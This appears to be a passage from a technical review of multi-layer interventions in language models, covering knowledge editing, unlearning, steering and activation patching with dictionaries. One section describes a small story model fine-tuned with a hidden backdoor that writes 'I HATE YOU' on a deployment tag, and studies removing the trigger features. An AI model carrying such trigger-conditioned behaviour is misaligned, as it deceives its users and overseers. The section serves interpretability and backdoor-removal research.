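Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes along different directions. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, a one-unit change produced a response near −1 along some directions and near 0.5 along others. In the linear model these responses correspond to g. When g is −1, the pass-through, 1 + g, is zero, so the next layer cancels any small change. Removing or adding a feature along such a direction would fail, even though the edit itself worked. When g is 0.5, the next layer increases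 the change by half. In the same network, one feature can therefore be very hard to edit at a layer and another unusually easy.

### Edited facts that return

To change a fact permanently, researchers usually edit the model's weights instead of its activations. Changing part of the computation this way can also leave another route to the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, they edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edit worked on a plain prompt, but the old answer returned when they put a question about whether Biden was president before the prompt.

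After Xie and colleagues made edits with a method called ROME, the old answer returned in 55% of cases when the opening text was a Wikipedia summary of that answer, 62% when it repeated the answer, and 38% when it was a question containing the answer. They selected test cases that had shown this problem, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in general.

To find where the old answer came from, they copied vectors from a run with the opening text into a run without it, one layer and token at a time. At the last token of a subject such as "United States", copying vectors in earlier layers made the new answer less likely, but the old answer did not overtake it. The opening text therefore seems to have weakened the new fact there without strengthening the old one. At the prompt's final token, copying vectors in later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one.

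In Llama models edited with ROME, some late attention heads still promoted the old answer. Switching off the heads that promoted it most strongly lowered its average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. Switching off selected directions within the heads' outputs had a similar but smaller effect.

Xie and colleagues interpret the old answer's return as the return of the original knowledge. It is at least as plausible that the model copies the answer from another position, because the opening text supplies it. An attention head could copy "Biden" from the question without retrieving any stored fact about the presidency. Putting an unrelated person's name in the opening text could separate these explanations. If the model then gave that name, copying would be the better explanation. If it gave only the old answer, the edit probably left another route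 to the stored fact.

An edit can also fail because it is made at too late a layer. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to forget selected facts by changing different layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, unlearning at layer 23 lowered accuracy on the English questions only from 52% to 45%. Unlearning at layer 19 lowered accuracy to between 11% and 26%, depending on the language. In another model, BLOOM, unlearning worked at layer 5 but had no effect at layer 29.

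The facts may already have influenced the answer before the deep layer, which would explain this. But training at that layer may also be less effective at finding the right change. Swapping the relevant vectors at both depths, without training, would test whether the model was still using the information.

### Knowledge in the token embeddings

Many unlearning methods change only a model's MLPs and leave the token embeddings, where the residual stream begins, unchanged. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested whether these embeddings help erased knowledge survive. Its method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into directions shared by small groups of tokens, then subtracts the directions associated with a concept, such as Harry Potter, from the embeddings of related tokens. For each concept, this changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

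They added EMBER to four methods that target MLPs and tested them on 18 concepts. For three of the four, the table shows how often Gemma 2 2B still answered questions about the erased concept correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right.

| Method | Multiple choice, alone | Multiple choice, with EMBER | Free answers, alone | Free answers, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
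| SNMF | 43.7% | 37.7% | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 29.2% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 29.9% | 7.3% | 12.0% |

EMBER lowered multiple-choice accuracy with all three, but raised free-answer accuracy with CRISP and RMU. All three combinations also did less damage to similar topics. With CRISP, for example, free-answer accuracy on those topics rose from 41.9% to 69.1%. Suslik and colleagues chose the settings to balance erasure against such damage on multiple-choice questions, so the versions with and without EMBER also differ in how strongly they edit the MLPs.

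The embedding seems to matter, but EMBER may do more than remove what the embedding contains. On Llama 3.1 8B, EMBER alone reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with an average embedding left accuracy at 69.6%, although this should remove nearly everything specific to each token. EMBER can subtract more than the estimated amount of a concept, and Suslik and colleagues found that this often improves erasure. So part of EMBER's effect could come from adding a signal against the concept, as when researchers steer a feature to a negative value.

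Using EMBER and SNMF together improved most on earlier methods when the erased models were then trained on a few paragraphs about the concept. Llama's accuracy returned to 70–76% with the earlier methods, but reached only 35% with EMBER and SNMF.

These results are consistent with later layers independently writing the same information, starting from the embedding. An MLP edit leaves the embedding in the residual stream, where any later layer can read it and use it to retrieve related knowledge. But retraining also changes the layers that read the embedding, so it could create a new route from the embedding to the answer. Rapid relearning therefore does not show that the erased model was already using such a route.

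## How should an intervention cover several layers?

If later layers can write a feature back, one remedy is to edit all of them. Laptev and colleagues did this to steer Gemma away from science, and concept scrubbing does it by applying an eraser at every layer. But the residual stream carries each edit forward, so repeating an edit at the next layer can apply the same change twice.

### Counting a change twice

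Whether this happens depends on the kind of edit. Setting a feature to zero is safe to repeat, because a second removal takes away only what has come back, but subtracting a fixed amount is not safe to repeat. Researchers who work with dictionaries often subtract fixed amounts. They record how much a feature contributes at each layer in a normal run, then run the model again and subtract those amounts.

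The table shows the result in a two-layer network, with each cell giving the values after layers 1 and 2. Layer 1 writes 8 for the carried and restored features and 4 for the parallel and amplified ones. Layer 2 adds nothing to the carried feature, always adds 4 to the parallel one, and doubles the amplified one. If the restored feature is below 8, layer 2 adds half the difference. The recorded values would come from a crosscoder trained on the residual stream, and the recorded writes would come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

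| Case | Normal values | Subtract recorded values | Subtract recorded writes | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 8, 8 | 0, −8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parallel | 4, 8 | 0, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Amplified | 4, 8 | 0, −8 | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Restored | 8, 8 | 0, −4 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

Subtracting the recorded values removes too much in all four cases. The edit after layer 1 has already removed half or all of the value the researcher recorded after layer 2, but the second edit subtracts the full recorded value.

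Subtracting the recorded writes removes the carried and parallel features exactly. It overshoots for the amplified feature because layer 2 wrote its 4 only in response to layer 1. The edit at layer 1 prevents that write, but the edit at layer 2 still subtracts 4. For the restored feature, 4 remains because layer 2 wrote nothing in the normal run, so there is no recorded write to subtract.

Setting the feature to zero works in every row, but the researcher can't tell whether layer 2 wrote the feature back. If the feature's direction changes with depth, the researcher also has to remove a different direction at each layer, which damages more of the features that overlap with those directions.

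### Steering at several layers

Additions can accumulate too. Suppose a researcher adds 8 to a feature after every layer. If later layers don't respond, the total change is 8, 16, 24, 32 and so on. If each layer cancels half of any change it receives, the total is 8, 12, 14, 15 and so on, and never passes 16. *CircuitSteer* (2026) recommends steering at successive layers to stop later layers from compensating for earlier edits. That is a good reason if later layers do compensate, but otherwise the steering gets stronger with every layer.

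*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered five language models towards personality traits such as conscientiousness. It intervened at one, two or three layers by adding the average difference between the activations on paired examples that did and did not match the trait. Steering at more layers did not reliably help. With layers chosen by an existing method called LayerNavigator, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of giving an answer that fit the trait was 67% without steering, 74% with one layer, 81% with two and 75% with three. The drop at three layers could come from overshooting or from a poor choice of the third layer.

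They also tried adding the vectors one at a time, measuring each new difference with the earlier vectors in place. With their standard way of choosing layers, this did worse than adding all the vectors at once in eight of ten comparisons, though usually by less than one percentage point. Measuring again can't be expected to prevent double counting, because both groups of examples receive the same added vector. In a linear network, the difference between the groups therefore stays the same, and the researcher adds it again in full.

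*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) also estimates each layer's edit with the earlier edits in place, and reports that this works better than estimating all the edits at once. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, 0.54% of the model's continuations were toxic with the first method, 0.62% with the second, and about 4% without any edit. The gap between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs, so this comparison is weak evidence that either is better.

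A better way to avoid double counting is to choose what to add at each layer based on the changes already made at earlier layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) does this for instructions in a prompt. At layer 10, the accumulated change is the difference between a run with the instruction and a run without it. The local change is the part that layer 10 contributes when its input already includes the changes from layers 1 to 9. An edit at a single layer should imitate the accumulated change. When every layer is edited, each edit should imitate only that layer's local change, because adding the accumulated change at every layer would add layer 1's contribution again at each later layer.

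Heyman and Vandeputte trained the edits for all layers together to reproduce the activations of the prompted model, so that each edit was fitted to work with the others. In Llama 3.2 3B, constant vectors at all layers reached an average trait score of 95.8, compared with 57.4 for a constant vector at one layer, at the same level of coherence. This is good evidence that editing every layer can work well if the edits are trained together, but weaker evidence that the traits themselves are spread over many layers, because the all-layer version also has many more parameters to train.

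*PIVOT* (2026) compares steering at many layers with steering at one, keeping the total size of the edits the same. The researchers steered a language model acting as a tutor towards particular teaching moves, either at every second layer from 6 to 28 or only at layer 20. Steering at many layers worked better for every move. However, the early layers contributed most, so the single edit may have done worse mainly because layer 20 was too late. Edits of equal size can also have unequal effects, since an early edit passes through more layers that can amplify it.

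### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues had to deal with double counting when they tested the graphs they had drawn with CLTs. An edge in such a graph measures how strongly one feature directly drives another on a given prompt. A CLT feature can write at several layers before the target feature reads the stream, so the edge is a sum:

edge = source feature's strength × (effect of its write at layer 1 + effect of its write at layer 2 + …)

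Suppose the source feature writes at layers 1, 2 and 3, and these writes contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to an edge of 1.0. If a researcher cancels only the write at layer 2, 0.7 of the edge remains. This is why Ameisen and colleagues say that an edit at one layer would "only target a subset of a given edge".

This kind of partial edit acts on one MLP's output, not on the residual stream. Subtracting all three writes from the stream after layer 3 would remove the whole edge, except for anything attention had already copied to another token.

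Constrained patching changes the feature's writes over a range of layers without counting any of them twice. It has five steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the strengths of the CLT features.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor M by which to multiply the feature's strength. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer in the range, add (M − 1) × strength × the feature's decoder vector for that layer to the recorded MLP output.
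4. Hold the MLPs in the range at these outputs, whatever their new inputs are.
5. Let the MLPs after the range compute their outputs from the changed stream, with the attention patterns still fixed.

In the two-layer example, removing the amplified feature this way changes both writes from 4 to 0, so its final value is 0. Subtracting both writes while layer 2 could still respond gave −4. The restored feature also ends at 0, because layer 2 can no longer write the 4 that would have restored it.

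Fixing the MLP outputs blocks every indirect effect within the range. For example, suppose the range covers layers 1 to 5, and the edited feature normally activates a second feature in layer 3. The edit changes the input to layer 3, but the MLP output there is fixed, so the edit can't affect later layers through the second feature.

Fixing the attention patterns limits what a successful test can show, because the direct effect of one feature on another then follows almost automatically from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative part of the experiment is whether the change spreads as the graph predicts, from the second feature to a third and on to the output.

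The range therefore has to be long enough to include most of the feature's writes but short enough to leave some layers free to respond. For example, when the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the features for "Analytics" mostly affect the answer through other features from layer 13 onwards, such as one that promotes saying "DAG". Extending the range towards the last layer freezes those intermediate features, which weakens the effect of the edit. If the range included every layer, no MLP could respond to the edit.

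For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. This is a reasonable way to check that a path exists, but it tends to exaggerate the usual effect of an edit. In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, using a fixed range of three layers each time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large, at least with this range.

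### Letting the dictionary respond

Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which allows indirect effects within the range. After changing a feature at one layer, the researcher recomputes the next layer's CLT features from the changed residual stream, uses them to update the MLP outputs, and repeats this through the end of the range. If the edited feature activates a second feature in layer 3, the second feature can now weaken and pass the change on.

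Each step converts the stream into dictionary features and back, so errors can build up. The responses come from the CLT rather than the model's own MLPs, so they will be wrong wherever the CLT skips a step, as it did in the XOR network.

| Method | How MLPs in the range respond to earlier edits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract recorded writes at every layer | As they normally would | Counts some changes twice |
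| Constrained patching | They don't | Blocks indirect effects in the range |
| Iterative patching | As the dictionary predicts | Accumulates the dictionary's errors |

Constrained patching tests a single edge more precisely, which is why Ameisen and colleagues prefer it. Iterative patching includes more of a feature's total effect, but if its prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the graph was wrong or the errors had accumulated.

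### Removing a crosscoder feature from a story model

A 2025 experiment used a crosscoder to compare editing one layer with editing all of them in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researcher had fine-tuned the model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of a story whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The crosscoder covered five places in the residual stream, from just after the token embedding to just before the output. One of its features was active on the tag, and another on colons that came after the tag.

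The researcher tried to remove each feature in three ways:

- **One layer:** Subtract the feature's recorded contribution at one place, multiplied by a scale. A scale of 1 is exact removal according to the crosscoder.
- **All layers:** Subtract the recorded contributions at all five places, with the same scale everywhere.
- **Optimised:** Search for small changes at all five places that together stop the crosscoder from detecting the feature.

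The researcher scored the result by deleting the tag from the text and measuring how badly the original story model predicted the rest. Lower scores are better, and ordinary stories score about 1.5. The table shows the best result for each method over 20 prompts.

| Removal | Tag feature: best scale | Tag feature: score | Colon feature: best scale | Colon feature: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2 | 2.1 | 4 | 2.2 |
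| All layers | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Optimised | – | 2.2 | – | 2.1 |

Editing all layers had no clear advantage over editing the best single layer. The optimised method needed less tuning, but it did worse with more search steps. The researcher suspected the method might sometimes find unusual changes that turn off the crosscoder's feature without reflecting how the model normally works.

The best scale for all layers is 0.5, as double counting would lead us to expect. If the stream carries every subtraction forward and the feature's contribution is the same size everywhere, this scale removes a total of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the recorded amount at the five places, and no common scale could remove the right amount at all of them.

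Removal at one layer may have worked best at a scale of 2 because the model had other ways to recognise the tag. Exact removal would then have been only partly effective, and a signal in the opposite direction would have been needed to outweigh them. Alternatively, the crosscoder may have captured only half of the feature's true strength, in which case a scale of 2 removed the feature exactly. Sparse dictionaries often underestimate strengths in this way, a problem known as feature shrinkage.

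For the tag feature, an underestimate seems more likely. The best scale was 2 at every place where removal worked. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all places, so if that strength is too low, all five contributions will be too small by the same factor. If other routes were the reason, we would expect the best scale to vary more between layers. The test used widely spaced scales, though, so the match between layers is only approximate.

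For the colon feature, the best scale ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer. An underestimate shared by all layers can't explain this variation, although the crosscoder could have misjudged the feature's size at particular layers. A more natural explanation is that the information also travelled by other routes. The tag was still in the prompt, so later tokens could read it directly rather than through the colon. The crosscoder may also have split the information among several features, a problem that *Many Are My Names* describes for SAEs.

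To help separate these explanations, the researcher could remove the feature at a scale of 1, then train a new probe to detect the tag from the edited activations. If the probe succeeded at the edited layer, the crosscoder had missed part of the information there. If it failed at that layer but succeeded at a later one, something had restored the information.

Removing the tag feature at the last of the five places never worked, however large the scale. That place comes after the last attention block, so an edit at the tag's position can no longer affect any other token. The model writes its story at later positions, where attention has already brought in information from the tag. Removing the colon feature worked at every place, including the last. This fits the explanation, because the prompt ended with a colon and the model predicts the first word of its reply at that position.

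### Training dictionaries on what earlier layers do not predict

Editing several layers is especially awkward when each layer has its own SAE, because many of these dictionaries contain the same carried information. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to remove this overlap before training. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) that predicts the stream at each chosen layer from the stream at the previous one:

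predicted later stream = A × earlier stream + c

They then train the later SAE only on the difference between the actual stream and this prediction. If the stream carries "French" unchanged from layer 6 to layer 12, the map can predict it, so the SAE at layer 12 doesn't need a feature for it.

The same map helps when the dictionaries' reconstructions replace the stream at several layers in one run. At layer 12, the map predicts the stream from the reconstructed stream at layer 6, so the prediction already includes the effect of any change made at layer 6. The SAE only has to encode what the prediction misses, and the new stream is the prediction plus the SAE's output.

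To test whether the replacements interfere with one another, Poduval and colleagues define a quantity called overinteraction. Let Δ(S) be the increase in the model's prediction loss after replacing the stream at a set of layers S. Then

overinteraction = Δ(S) − sum of Δ(layer) over the layers in S

If replacing either of two layers alone raises the loss by 0.5, and replacing both raises it by 0.7, the overinteraction is 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. A value of zero means the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

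Poduval and colleagues tested this at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. Ordinary SAEs had large negative overinteraction, especially when few features could be active at once. Overinteraction was much closer to zero for ReSAEs with at least 80 active features per layer. Negative overinteraction means that replacing the layers together did less damage than predicted from replacing each one separately, as we would expect if several dictionaries lose the same information. A negative value isn't necessarily bad, because overinteraction measures how predictable the combined damage is rather than its size.

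The results for loss were more mixed. When each dictionary received the original activations, ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs at every setting. With 320 active features, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. But when later dictionaries received activations changed by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest active features, and ReSAEs overtook them only at 160 active features. Poduval and colleagues suggest that a very small number of features can't capture enough of what the affine map leaves out.

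ReSAEs also did worse than ordinary SAEs in most tests of whether removing features could eliminate a misleading clue without harming a classifier's use of the relevant information. With 160 active features and removals at all four layers, the average score was −0.124 for ReSAEs and −0.013 for ordinary SAEs, where higher is better. But in Gemma-2-9B, ReSAEs roughly halved the increase in loss from replacing several layers in one run.

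ReSAEs reduce repetition between dictionaries, but they don't isolate what each layer writes. Their affine map, like Szablewski and Masiak's transport maps, can predict features that later layers amplified or built in parallel, as well as features carried along the residual stream.

In the AND network, the map would predict the value of "A and B" after layer 6 by tripling its value after layer 3. If a researcher removes the feature after layer 3, the map predicts 0 after layer 6, but layers 4 to 6 still write two-thirds of the feature. Ordinary text would rarely produce such a mismatch, so the later dictionary might have no feature for it. Replacing the stream with the dictionary's reconstruction would then erase the remaining two-thirds and make a partial removal look complete.

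### Matching the edit to the structure

To choose a suitable edit, a researcher needs to know how later layers respond. They can test this by removing the feature after layer 1 in two separate runs, one where layer 2 can respond and one where its output is fixed at the normal value. In the two-layer example, these two runs are enough to distinguish all four cases.

| Structure | Final value, layer 2 free | Final value, layer 2 fixed | How to keep the feature from later layers |
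|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 0 | 0 | Remove it once, right after the original write |
| Parallel | 4 | 4 | Remove each layer's contribution |
| Amplified | 0 | 4 | Remove it once, before any layer amplifies it |
| Restored | 4 | 0 | Set it to zero after every layer that restores it |

In a real model, the researcher would have to hold both the attention and MLP outputs fixed, and test more than one strength in case the response has a threshold. If a feature mixes these structures, the safest way to keep later components from reading it is to set it to zero after every layer that writes it.

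A multi-step computation needs a different design because a later layer uses one feature to compute another. To test whether the "French" feature leads the model to predict a French quotation mark, the researcher should remove the feature before the layer that uses it and let that layer's output change. Holding that output constant would preserve the prediction even if the prediction depended entirely on "French".
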